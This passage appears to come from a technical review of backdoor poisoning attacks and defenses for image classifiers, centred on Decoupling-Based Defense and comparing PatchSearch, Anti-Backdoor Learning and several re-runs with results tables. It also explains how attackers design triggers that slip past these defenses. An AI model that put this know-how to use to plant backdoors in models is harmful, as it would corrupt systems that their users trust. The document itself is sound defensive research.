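A patch or a composite is easy to spot by looking at the pictures. Less visible triggers avoid this, but an encoder trained to match altered views of a picture learns to ignore small changes. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that a trigger cannot implant a backdoor in a perfectly trained encoder if the trigger is itself one of the alterations used in training. Such an encoder's features have similarity 1 for any two alterations of the same picture, so a picture of a ship with the trigger would have features pointing the same way as those of its other altered versions. They argue that real encoders, though imperfect, also ignore changes that merely resemble the training alterations.

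Their experiments support this. WaNet's warp works well in supervised training, but its average success rate over six pairs of datasets was only 10.9%, even when the attacker could retrain the encoder directly, which is a much stronger position than poisoning data. A trigger in the style of Instagram's Kelvin filter reached 25.9%. The theorem may also help explain why WaNet did so badly against DBD.

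CTRL is the best-known attempt to backdoor self-supervised learning by poisoning data alone. Li and colleagues published it in 2023 as *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-Supervised Learning*. Its trigger changes an image's frequencies instead of adding a visible patch. Success rates vary widely between re-runs on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured 85.3% with SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam, while Chen, Gui and colleagues measured 22.0%, 13.4% and 13.4%.

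Blur may explain most of the gap. When Chen, Gui and colleagues removed Gaussian blur from the alterations, CTRL's success rates rose to 81.1%, 67.9% and 68.5%, close to the other group's figures. With blur, CTRL never exceeded 5% on ImageNet-100. DBD's SimCLR stage includes blur, which probably weakens this trigger, but this is a guess based on encoders trained in other work.

Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, INACTIVE, around the theorem. It searches for a faint color change that differs as much as possible in hue, saturation and brightness from the training alterations, and its average success rate is 99.1%. But the attacker needs a finished encoder to retrain, so INACTIVE threatens people who download encoders from others, not people who pretrain on untrusted pictures as DBD does.

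### Pretraining by filling in hidden parts

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in the hidden part of a picture, 75% of it in these experiments, rather than by comparing views. When Saha and colleagues applied their patch attack to it, false positives rose only from 13 to 82, which is 1.7% of the maximum.

They warn that this may not be due to the training task. Linear probes on MAE features did badly with 1% of the labels, so they fine-tuned the whole network instead, and fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor. They also used a vision transformer (ViT-B) instead of a ResNet-18.

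Experiments by Tejankar and colleagues help separate these explanations. They trained the same ViT-B at the same poisoning rate with MoCo-v3, which matches views. A linear probe gave 1,709 false positives, and fine-tuning the whole network on clean labels reduced this to 686. A poisoned MAE, also fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, gave 98. Fine-tuning and architecture therefore explain some of the difference but apparently not all of it. The comparison is loose because the MoCo-v3 figures average ten target classes and the MAE figure only four.

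MAE isn't an obvious replacement for SimCLR in DBD. DBD's second stage fits a linear layer on frozen features, and MAE did badly when this was done with 1% of the labels, although DBD has labels for the whole training set. With full fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, the poisoned MAE reached 65.7% accuracy on clean pictures, against 78.2% for a MoCo-v3 model that Tejankar and colleagues had defended. With 10% of the labels, the two were nearly equal, at 84.0% and 84.9%.

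### What DBD's own tests cover

Huang and colleagues believe any self-supervised method would work in DBD. They replaced SimCLR with MoCo v2 and BYOL on CIFAR-10 and ran the same four attacks. All combinations gave attack success rates between 0.2% and 1.7%, with clean accuracy between 90.1% and 93.0%.

This shows that the choice among these three methods matters little against these attacks. It doesn't support the broader claim, because all three learn by matching altered views of the same picture. The auto-encoder that Wang and colleagues tried mostly failed to group pictures by what they show, so at least one kind of label-free training would be a poor fit. The figures also measure the classifier after all three stages, so we can't tell from them whether the encoders differ.

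The patch attack produced much larger differences between methods, with BYOL three times as vulnerable as MoCo v2 in the original experiment. DBD's tests don't include that attack. Huang and colleagues mention three papers on backdooring self-supervised learning in their related-work section, including Saha and colleagues' paper, but call these attacks out of scope because the attacker would "need to control other training components", such as the loss, in addition to the data.

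The patch attack paper states explicitly that the attacker has no control over the training, whereas in BadEncoder the attacker retrains an encoder. DBD's threat model lets the attacker change the training images in any way, which clearly includes pasting a patch on half the images of one class and leaving the labels alone.

DBD's closest test is the label-consistent attack, which also puts triggers only on pictures of the target class, and which DBD held to 0.3%. But that attack was much weaker against the pretraining stage. Its trigger, the 2×2 BadNets patch, covered 0.4% of the picture and was on 25% of the target class, while Saha and colleagues put a patch covering 5% of the picture, at varying positions, on 50% of the class. The distortion in the label-consistent attack also works against the link that the patch attack depends on. The result is therefore weak evidence that DBD would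 stop the patch attack, and weaker evidence that it would stop noisy alignment.

Huang and colleagues did test one attack designed against the pretraining stage. Their attacker has the entire clean dataset, trains an encoder g on it, and looks for a trigger pattern t that makes triggered pictures form a cluster of their own. If G(x; t) is picture x with the trigger, the attacker minimizes

(1/M) Σ_x d( g(G(x; t)), c′ ) − (1/K) Σ_i d( c′, c_i ),

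where d is the distance between feature vectors, c′ is the average feature vector of the M triggered pictures, and c_i is the average for class i out of K. The first term packs the triggered pictures together, and the second moves them away from all the classes. The trigger could cover the full 32×32 picture, with no requirement to look inconspicuous.

Without a defense, this attack succeeded on 99.7% of triggered pictures. With DBD, it succeeded on 1.02%, and the model classified 93.2% of clean pictures correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the trigger is tuned to the attacker's encoder and loses its effect when the defender trains a new one from a different random start.

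If so, the test is weak. The attacker optimized the trigger against a fixed encoder, but the defender's encoder learns from pictures that contain the trigger, and a serious attack would account for that. The formula also leaves out random crops, so the search doesn't favor triggers that survive them. And the attacker still tries to put the triggered pictures in a separate cluster, as in an attack on supervised training. Noisy alignment is designed to put them inside the target class, and it doesn't require a copy of the defender's encoder.

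### Removing the poisoned pictures before pretraining again

Tejankar and colleagues propose PatchSearch, which looks for triggered pictures without labels or trusted data. The defender pretrains an encoder on the poisoned set, uses it to find suspicious pictures, removes them, and pretrains again.

PatchSearch divides the feature vectors into 1,000 clusters. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an image that most influences its cluster assignment, pastes that region onto other images, and counts how many of them move to the first image's cluster. A trigger moves many more images than a patch of dog fur does. To save time, PatchSearch scores two images per cluster in each round and drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, so it examines only about 6% of the training set. It then trains a small classifier on the 20 highest-scoring patches and uses it to scan every image for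 similar patches.

At the 0.5% poisoning rate, the classifier found 98% to 99% of the triggered images. Only about half of the images it flagged were poisoned, but it removed so few (1,100 to 1,600 of 127,000) that clean accuracy changed by at most half a point. The attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8% with MoCo-v3 and from 42.0% to 0.7% with BYOL.

They also tried i-CutMix, a version of CutMix that needs no labels. It lowered the MoCo-v3 figure to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy by five points. Pasting black boxes or random noise instead of pieces of other pictures had almost no effect, so the benefit does not come from covering up the trigger. They think the pieces of other pictures force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of one small region. In supervised training, ordinary CutMix did nothing against dirty-label attacks.

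PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. The attack on ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 was too weak for the search to find the poisoned images, so Tejankar and colleagues used a more vulnerable ViT-B to clean the data and then trained the ResNet-18 on the result. The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the object in the image, which excludes overlays like Blended and warps like WaNet.

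## Fitting the classifier on frozen features and keeping only low-loss samples

A defender using DBD looks for labels that don't fit their pictures, rather than searching the pictures for triggers as with PatchSearch. In the second stage of DBD, Huang and colleagues train a linear layer on top of the frozen encoder using all the labels, then keep the labels of only the 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the smallest losses. Gao and colleagues timed this stage at 80 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with more than eight hours for the pretraining.

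Huang and colleagues only want as few poisoned pictures as possible in the labeled pool, and they accept that many clean pictures will lose their labels.

### Cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy (CE). If the model gives a picture's label y the probability p_y, then

CE = −log p_y.

The loss is 0 when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. A picture with a wrong label therefore has a large loss and a strong influence on training.

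DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed this loss for training sets with many wrong labels. Write the label as a list q, with 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy is then −Σ q_k log p_k. The reverse cross-entropy (RCE) swaps p and q, which puts log 0 into the formula, so they replace log 0 with a negative constant A. This gives

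RCE = −Σ p_k log q_k = −A(1 − p_y), and SCE = α·CE + β·RCE.

Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 1. Here are two trucks, with A = −4 chosen for the example:

| Picture | Given label | p_y | CE | RCE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck without trigger | truck | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Truck with trigger | cat | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 4.31 |

Both losses are far higher for the mislabeled truck than for the other one. For any one trained layer, they sort the pictures in the same order, because both fall whenever p_y rises. Ranking by SCE instead of CE would keep the same 25,000 pictures, so SCE can change the selection only by changing how the layer trains.

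Huang and colleagues support their choice with a plot of the losses under BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate, in which SCE leaves a much wider gap between poisoned and clean pictures than CE does. They scaled all the losses to run from 0 to 1, which accounts for some of the gap. If the worst picture in the set has p_y = 0.00001, the two trucks above are 0.33 apart on the scaled axis with CE and 0.76 apart with SCE, although their order and their probabilities are the same.

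The effect on training is more important. Under CE, a picture's pull on the weights of its label is proportional to 1 − p_y, as in the update rule given earlier. With SCE and the values above, that factor becomes (1 − p_y)(0.1 + 4p_y):

| p_y | Factor with CE | Factor with SCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

With CE, the mislabeled truck changes the weights ten times as much as the correctly labeled one, but with SCE only half as much. A layer trained with SCE therefore mostly ignores labels that contradict what it has already learned, as long as it has learned the true classes first.

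Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that RCE tolerates wrong labels. Uniformly random wrong labels add the same penalty to every classifier, so they don't change which one is best as long as fewer than 90% of the labels in a ten-class set are wrong. If the wrong labels favor particular classes, as in a backdoor attack, the proof also requires a classifier that fits the clean data perfectly. A linear layer on SimCLR features doesn't come close to a perfect fit, and the theorem covers RCE without the CE term. SCE is therefore a sensible choice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work here. Two other losses designed for wrong labels worked about as well in DBD, with attack success rates of at most 1.5% after all three stages.

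### What the frozen features give on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues measured how far a linear layer on the frozen encoder gets without the third stage. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent:

| Training of the linear layer | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, CE | 82.3 / 5.2 | 81.9 / 12.2 | 80.3 / 9.5 | 82.1 / 5.9 |
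| All labels, SCE | 82.3 / 5.1 | 82.3 / 6.2 | 81.2 / 7.1 | 81.8 / 5.4 |
| SCE, then further training on the low-loss half | 78.9 / 4.0 | 78.8 / 3.7 | 78.5 / 5.9 | 77.4 / 1.4 |

Compared with CE, SCE halves the success rate of Blended and lowers that of WaNet by about a quarter. It makes almost no difference for the two small-patch attacks, which already had low success rates with CE.

Some of the remaining 5% is probably the ordinary confusion mentioned earlier. The rate of this confusion would be about 2% if the layer spread its errors evenly over the wrong classes, and higher for cats, which look like dogs and other animals. We can't tell how much of the 5% comes from a backdoor without knowing how often the same layer labels untriggered pictures "cat".

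Training the layer further on the low-loss half lowers the attack success rate again, but it also lowers clean accuracy by three to four points. Huang and colleagues attribute both changes to removing the high-loss pictures, which include difficult clean ones as well as poisoned ones. The third stage brings clean accuracy back above 91%.

### Poisoned pictures in the labeled pool

A random half of the training set would contain about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures. Huang and colleagues counted how many were in DBD's labeled pool and how many remained after two older filters:

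| Method | Pictures kept | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD, second stage | 25,000 | 8 | 6 | 38 |
| Spectral signatures, lighter filter | 42,500 | 1,801 | 2,421 | 2,500 |
| Spectral signatures, heavier filter | 35,000 | 1,186 | 2,067 | 2,400 |
| Activation clustering | 37,786 to 45,546 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Both older methods start from a network trained on the poisoned labels. For each class, spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the pictures that lie farthest along it. Activation clustering divides each class into two clusters and removes the one that looks suspicious. The 5,000 figure for WaNet can't be right, because the attacker poisoned only 2,500 pictures. But the filter clearly failed, because a model trained on what it kept had an attack success rate of 99%.

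Models trained on the output of spectral signatures had attack success rates of 98% to 100% for all three attacks. Activation clustering stopped BadNets and Blended completely, but clean accuracy fell to 85.9% and 77.2%.

The comparison favors DBD because it keeps far fewer labels. Huang and colleagues also compared DBD with spectral signatures when each flagged the same number of pictures in the target class. With 2,250 pictures flagged, the share that was really poisoned was:

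| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD, highest losses | 70% | 75% | 97% |
| Spectral signatures | 81% | 35% | 7% |

DBD is far better on Blended and WaNet but worse on BadNets. On BadNets, about 1,580 of the 2,250 flagged pictures are poisoned, and the other 670 are clean cats with equally high losses. About 920 poisoned pictures are not flagged, but only eight of them are in the low-loss half of the training set. The highest losses therefore don't separate poisoned pictures from clean ones very precisely, and DBD gets its clean labeled pool by discarding half of all labels.

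### Why low loss means "poisoned" in Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) instead treat low loss as a sign of poisoning. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the pictures poisoned, using the labels from the start, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean pictures separately. In all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones. In six of them, the loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs.

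Ordinary training can change the whole network, so a single filter for the patch is enough to fit all the poisoned pictures. Fitting the clean ones takes many epochs because the network has to learn what trucks, cats and ships look like. The poisoned pictures are therefore the easiest in the set to fit.

DBD freezes the encoder in the second stage, so it can't develop a filter for the patch. If it didn't learn one earlier from the unlabeled pictures, a truck with the patch has features like any other truck's, but its label differs from those of thousands of similar pictures. That makes it one of the hardest pictures for the classifier to fit, along with clean pictures that happen to look like another class.

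Li, Koren and colleagues found that simply deleting the pictures with low losses doesn't work. Some poisoned pictures still have high losses, and after about 20 epochs many clean ones have low losses too. Their method, ABL, therefore uses the loss

sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ

for the first 20 epochs, where ℓ is the picture's ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. When a picture's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. This stops the clean pictures from catching up, while the poisoned ones still tend to fall below the threshold. After 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, or 500 on CIFAR-10. For the remaining 80 epochs, the network minimizes the loss on the other pictures and maximizes it on those 500, which breaks the link between trigger and label. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.0% for BadNets and 16.2% for Blended.

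ABL works best against triggers that a network learns quickly. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect that Blended is harder because its overlay mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean pictures. DBD doesn't depend on how quickly the network learns the trigger, but it needs an encoder that hasn't learned the trigger. If the encoder has learned it, as the supervised encoder described earlier had, the poisoned pictures have the lowest losses and keep their false labels.

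Gao and colleagues found that the order of the losses can reverse within one epoch. They started from a partly trained model that had learned without most of the false labels, so its losses on poisoned pictures were high. After one epoch of ordinary training on all the labels, those losses were close to zero, while difficult clean pictures still had high losses. In their method, this epoch updates only the last three layers.

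### When the last layer alone can learn the backdoor

A frozen encoder is not enough if its features already contain a usable sign of the trigger. Suppose the encoder turns a clean picture into the vector z, and the trigger changes this to z + δ, with the same δ for every picture. The earlier argument about pixels then applies to features. A linear layer that classifies clean trucks as trucks and triggered trucks as cats, each by a margin of at least τ, must satisfy

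(w_cat − w_truck) · δ ≥ 2τ.

Whether training finds such weights depends on how they change the scores of clean pictures. Let v be a direction of length 1 in the feature space. Let d = v · δ be the distance that the trigger moves a picture along v, and let σ be the standard deviation of v · z over clean pictures. Suppose we add λv to the "cat" weights and adjust the constant term of the "cat" score so that the average "cat" score of clean pictures stays the same. The "cat" score of a triggered picture then rises by about λd, and that of a clean picture typically changes by λσ, up or down.

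Suppose a triggered truck scores higher for "truck" than for "cat" by G. To reverse this, λ has to be at least G/d, which changes the scores of clean pictures by about Gσ/d. If G is 4 and the trigger moves pictures by eight standard deviations, clean scores change by only about 0.5, so the layer can learn the backdoor with almost no effect on clean pictures. If the trigger moves them by half a standard deviation, clean scores change by about 8, twice the truck's original lead. Many clean pictures would then be misclassified, and their losses would push the weights back.

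The best direction for the layer is the one that makes d/σ as large as possible. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean features, the maximum is

d/σ = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ).

This is a standard result for separating two groups with a linear rule, and it means that a small shift is enough to separate them if clean pictures hardly differ from one another in that direction. A triggered truck can then have mostly trucks as neighbors and still be easy for a linear layer to separate from them. The t-SNE maps and neighbor votes described earlier can't rule this out, because they depend on overall distance.

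If δ differs from picture to picture, only its average helps the attacker, and the variation adds to σ. A trigger that looks different on every picture can therefore still work if the encoder responds similarly to all its versions, as it may with the input-aware attack.

SCE delays this kind of learning but doesn't prevent it. A false label has little influence while p_cat is near zero. Its influence grows as p_cat rises and, with the values used above, is largest when p_cat is about one half. If the shift is strong enough to raise p_cat that far, SCE speeds up the rest of the learning. The poisoned pictures then have low losses, so the selection step puts them in the labeled pool with their false labels.

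Blended also defeated DBD in some of the 2023 re-runs by Gao and colleagues. The attack's success rate after the full defense was 0.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.9% on GTSRB and 100% on the ImageNet subset. Traffic signs of one class look much alike, so σ may be small in many directions on GTSRB, and a faint overlay could stand out more than it does on photographs. This doesn't explain the ImageNet result, where Huang and colleagues had measured 0.2% for the same attack. The two groups used different random subsets, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Counting the poisoned pictures in the labeled pool would show whether the failure began in the second stage.

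### How many labels to keep

Huang and colleagues consider the share of labels to keep the only important setting in DBD. A larger share gives the third stage more correct labels but also more poisoned ones. They report that the defense still had fairly high clean accuracy when it kept only 30% of the labels, and that the attack success rate was close to zero at every share they tested. They warn that a very large share could bring the backdoor back.

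By a rough estimate, the defender could keep up to 78% of the samples at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with the default of 50%. This assumes that the linear layer correctly predicts about 82% of the clean labels and none of the false ones, so its predictions match 0.95 × 0.82, or 78%, of all labels. Keeping more would mean including samples whose labels differ from the layer's predictions, and among these, poisoned pictures are mixed in with difficult clean ones. The limit falls to 66% at a 20% poisoning rate, and to 50% when the attacker has poisoned about 39% of the set. The true limits are probably lower, because the estimate assumes that the false labels don't make the layer less accurate.

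The low-loss half also contains mostly easy images, and some classes have more of these than others. When Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced 40% of CIFAR-10 labels at random, a network trained with cross-entropy reached about 60% accuracy on cats and over 90% on the easiest class. If DBD's linear layer has similar trouble with cats, relatively few clean cat images will keep their labels. Huang and colleagues use cats as the target class, so their attacks may look slightly weaker than attacks on an easier class would.

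### Triggered pictures with correct labels

Spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on poisoned and clean pictures forming separate groups in the features of a supervised network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed an attack to blur this separation. They put the trigger on pictures from all classes but relabeled only some of them as the target class. The others, which they called regularization samples, kept their correct labels. Because the trigger alone no longer predicts the target class, the network has to combine it with the rest of the picture.

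This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses a fainter trigger in training than at test time. In the version based on Blended, each training picture gets a random half of the overlay's 16 pieces at 15% opacity, while test pictures get the whole overlay at 20%. With 150 relabeled pictures and 150 regularization samples on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time without a defense. A second version, which uses patches and two regularization samples for each relabeled picture, succeeded 97.5% of the time.

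The strongest detector they tested, SPECTRE, removed at least 96% of the poisoned pictures in six older attacks while discarding about 0.2% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues got much worse results from the two filters they compared with DBD. Against the new attacks, SPECTRE removed 6.9% and 0% of the relabeled pictures. The attack needed both parts of its design. Without the regularization samples, SPECTRE removed 67% of the relabeled pictures, and without the changes to the trigger, the attack's success rate was only 52%. The attack also became easier to detect when the attacker relabeled around 1,000 pictures.

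Qi and colleagues tested supervised features and did not focus on defenses like DBD. The regularization samples should do little against DBD's selection step, which doesn't need the poisoned pictures to form a group. On label-free features, a triggered truck labeled "cat" still has a large loss, while one labeled "truck" fits its neighbors and keeps its label, which is harmless. The correctly labeled pictures also make it harder for the last layer to learn the shift δ, since only about 55% of triggered pictures in the Blended version have the target label.

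The stronger trigger at test time could be more of a problem. In a linear layer, the trigger adds to the "cat" score in proportion to how far it shifts the features, so if the full overlay shifts them twice as far as the fainter version, it adds twice as much. The layer could then learn the trigger too weakly to lower the losses of the relabeled pictures but strongly enough to respond to the full trigger. The selection would work as intended, but fine-tuning would still start from a classifier with a weak backdoor.

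## Fine-tuning with the suspicious labels removed

After the second stage of DBD, the linear layer classifies about 82% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but still assigns 5% to 7% of triggered ones to the target class. In the third stage, the defender unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole network on 25,000 pictures with labels and 25,000 without. This should recover the missing accuracy and weaken the remaining link between the trigger and the target class. It is also the first time the encoder trains on labels, including any false ones that got through the selection.

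### MixMatch step by step

Huang and colleagues use MixMatch, a semi-supervised method from 2019. Each training step takes a batch of labeled pictures and an equally large batch of unlabeled ones, and does four things:

1. **Guess.** The network classifies several randomly altered copies of each unlabeled picture, and MixMatch averages the probabilities. Call the average for class c p̄_c.
2. **Sharpen.** The pseudo-label gives class c the probability q_c = p̄_c^(1/T) / Σ_k p̄_k^(1/T). With T = 0.5, the value here, this squares the averages and rescales them to add up to 1.
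3. **Mix.** Each picture gets a random partner from either batch and a random weight w between 0.5 and 1. The network trains on the blend w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, with the labels blended in the same proportion.
4. **Add the losses.** Blends that are mostly a labeled picture get the cross-entropy loss L_X. Blends that are mostly an unlabeled picture get a squared error, L_U, which is the average of ‖p − q‖²/K over the batch, where p is the network's prediction and K is the number of classes. The total is L_X + λL_U.

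The squared error limits the damage from a bad guess, because ‖p − q‖² is never more than 2. Huang and colleagues set λ to 15 on CIFAR-10 and 6 on their ImageNet subset, so an unlabeled picture can add at most 15 × 2/10 = 3 to the loss on CIFAR-10 and 6 × 2/30 = 0.4 on the subset. Cross-entropy has no such limit, and a labeled picture whose label gets a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9. The labeled pool, including any poisoned pictures in it, therefore has much more influence on the 30-class subset than on CIFAR-10.

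Fine-tuning lasts 190 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on the ImageNet subset. After every epoch, the defender ranks all the pictures again by the loss on their original labels. A difficult clean picture can therefore get its label back once the network has improved, but a poisoned picture can too if the network starts to learn the trigger.

### A triggered dog labeled "cat"

Take a picture of a dog with the BadNets patch and the label "cat". If the encoder mostly ignores the patch, the selection step puts the picture in the unlabeled pool. With two altered copies, its pseudo-label might come about like this:

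| Step | Dog | Cat | Other eight classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for first copy | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Prediction for second copy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After sharpening | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Sharpening has increased the ratio of dog to cat from 3:1 to 9:1. If MixMatch then blends the dog image with a clean truck image at w = 0.8, the target is about 0.71 dog, 0.20 truck and 0.08 cat. The blended image still has the patch in its corner at most of its strength, and training now pushes the network away from predicting "cat" when the patch is present.

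The same happens with triggered trucks, ships and frogs. Each picture weakly links the patch to its own class, so the patch doesn't help distinguish the classes. Only the eight BadNets pictures that kept their false labels counteract this.

A dog is the worst case when the target is "cat", because networks often confuse the two. Suppose the average were 0.45 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog". Sharpening would make it 0.55 and 0.44, and the network would learn from this picture to link the patch with cats. A few such pictures do little harm as long as the triggered trucks and ships get the right pseudo-labels.

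However, if the trigger is strong enough to push most triggered pictures toward "cat", the procedure helps the attacker. Their pseudo-labels are then "cat" and their losses are low, so the next ranking restores their false labels. The third stage should therefore erase a weak backdoor but complete a strong one. This is a deduction from the algorithm, but it fits several of the results below.

### The 2022 results

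Huang and colleagues tested three dirty-label attacks on three datasets, the third a set of 30 people's faces from VGGFace2:

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, DBD | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.9% | 92.4% | 100% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 94.1% | 92.2% | 98.3% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.3% | 91.2% | 98.6% | 0.39% |
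| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.2% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 82.1% | 81.6% | 95.6% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 81.0% | 82.1% | 96.2% | 0.33% |
| VGGFace2 | BadNets | 91.5% | 89.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% |
| VGGFace2 | Blended | 93.4% | 93.3% | 98.9% | 0.09% |
| VGGFace2 | WaNet | 91.4% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 0% |

The paper's claim that clean accuracy drops by less than two points under dirty-label attacks holds on the ImageNet subset but not on CIFAR-10, where the drops it reports are 2.5 points for BadNets and 3.1 for WaNet.

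The two other defenses in the paper's comparison that need no trusted pictures did much worse. DPSGD adds noise to the training updates so that no small group of pictures has much influence. Even with the best noise level for each attack, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 44% and 53%. ShrinkPad shrinks each test picture and pads it with black pixels, which moves the trigger. It stopped most BadNets pictures, but 86% of those with WaNet's warp still triggered the backdoor.

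Huang and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 to as much as 20%. At that rate, 10,000 triggered pictures share the label "cat" with 5,000 real cats, so two of every three "cat" labels are false. They report that no backdoor formed and that clean accuracy stayed high. The size of the BadNets patch also made little difference, with attack success rates between 0.7% and 1.3% for patches from one pixel to 16.

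### What the third stage adds

In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the third stage raised clean accuracy by about ten points under every attack, compared with stopping after the linear layer. It also brought attack success rates below 2%.

This stage both unfreezes the encoder and adds the unlabeled images, and the ablation doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The closest control trains the linear layer further on the low-loss half but keeps the encoder frozen. Fine-tuning the whole network on that half alone would show how much the pseudo-labels contribute.

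*Two Sides of the Same Coin* comes close to providing that missing control, but for a different defense. Its method, HARVEY, uses a deliberately backdoored model to find the poisoned pictures, then trains a new network on the rest. The split is nearly perfect, so ordinary training on the clean part already gave low attack success rates on CIFAR-10. Training on both parts with MixMatch lowered them further under all four attacks tested, for example from 0.56% to 0.07% for BadNets and from 1.22% to 0.48% for WaNet. Clean accuracy rose under one attack and fell under three, by about a point at most. So training on unlabeled triggered pictures seems to teach the network to ignore the trigger, but the effect is small when the split is this good.

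The third stage can't repair an encoder that already has a backdoor, as the earlier test with a supervised encoder showed.

### Re-runs by other groups

Gao and colleagues ran DBD against six attacks, one of them clean-label, on four datasets. Of the 24 attack success rates, 19 were at most 2.5%, one was 9.8% (WaNet on the ImageNet subset), and four were 99.9% or 100%. The four failures were the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and Blended on GTSRB and the ImageNet subset. None of these failures was detectable from clean accuracy. On GTSRB, clean accuracy was about six points below that of an undefended network whether or not the backdoor survived.

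The Blended attack result on the ImageNet subset conflicts with the 2022 paper. The input-aware failures and the GTSRB result don't, because Huang and colleagues didn't test that attack or that dataset.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports much worse results for DBD. Its experiments poisoned 10% of the training set and used class 0 ("airplane" on CIFAR-10) as the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, every attack succeeded completely. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Blended succeeded 99.9% of the time, and even BadNets succeeded 14.7% of the time.

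In contrast, *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) reports mostly good results for DBD. However, its clean accuracy and attack success figures for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on CIFAR-10 match those of Huang and colleagues (2022) after rounding. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the 2025 paper describes a poisoning rate of 10% and target class 0, while Huang and colleagues used 5% and "cat". Sabolić and colleagues probably copied these figures, in which case they don't independently confirm the earlier results.

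They also tested several attacks and datasets that the 2022 paper didn't cover. On CIFAR-100, DBD held the success rates of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to at most 0.4%, but it failed completely against an attack that hides its trigger in the picture's frequencies. That attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. DBD also failed when they put BadNets and the label-consistent attack into the same copy of CIFAR-10. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and clean accuracy was only 79.1%.

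The results for Blended show how far the papers disagree:

| Experiment | Dataset | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy with DBD | Attack success with DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.2% | 1.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 90.3% | 99.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 5% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
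| Gao and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 5% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Sabolić and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 10% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Sabolić and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| Gao and colleagues | GTSRB | 5% | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| *Two Sides of the Same Coin* | Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 51.7% | 100% |

### Does the last layer implant the backdoor?

Gao and colleagues blame DBD's failures on the false labels in its second stage. As evidence, they point to the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, where the poisoned share of the labeled pool reached 9.2%. A random half of the training data would be 5% poisoned, and the maximum is 10%, with all 2,500 poisoned pictures in the pool. So about 2,300 of them kept their false labels, and the ranking did far worse than chance.

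This shows that the network had learned the trigger, but not when it did so. The 9.2% is the highest share at any point in the defense, and the feedback in the third stage could have raised it to that level from a much smaller share.

Fitting the last layer on all the labels also did little harm in the earlier tests with a frozen SimCLR encoder. Gao and colleagues do much the same thing in a version of their defense, ASD, that uses no trusted pictures from the poisoned dataset. They freeze an encoder and train the last layer on the whole poisoned set for one epoch. Attack success was about 9% to 10% under all four attacks tested, roughly the rate of random guessing, and the complete defense then worked. The test didn't include the input-aware attack.

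The figures in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* allow a better check, because they give the poisoned share of DBD's labeled half for two networks. With 10% poisoning, a random half would again have the same share as the whole set, 10%, and the maximum is 20%. On CIFAR-10, the results for the dirty-label attacks were:

| Attack | ResNet-18: poisoned share | ResNet-18: attack success | WRN-16-1: poisoned share | WRN-16-1: attack success |
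|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.9% | 14.7% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| WaNet | 2.8% | 15.3% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Trojan | 8.9% | 100% | 2.7% | 14.2% |
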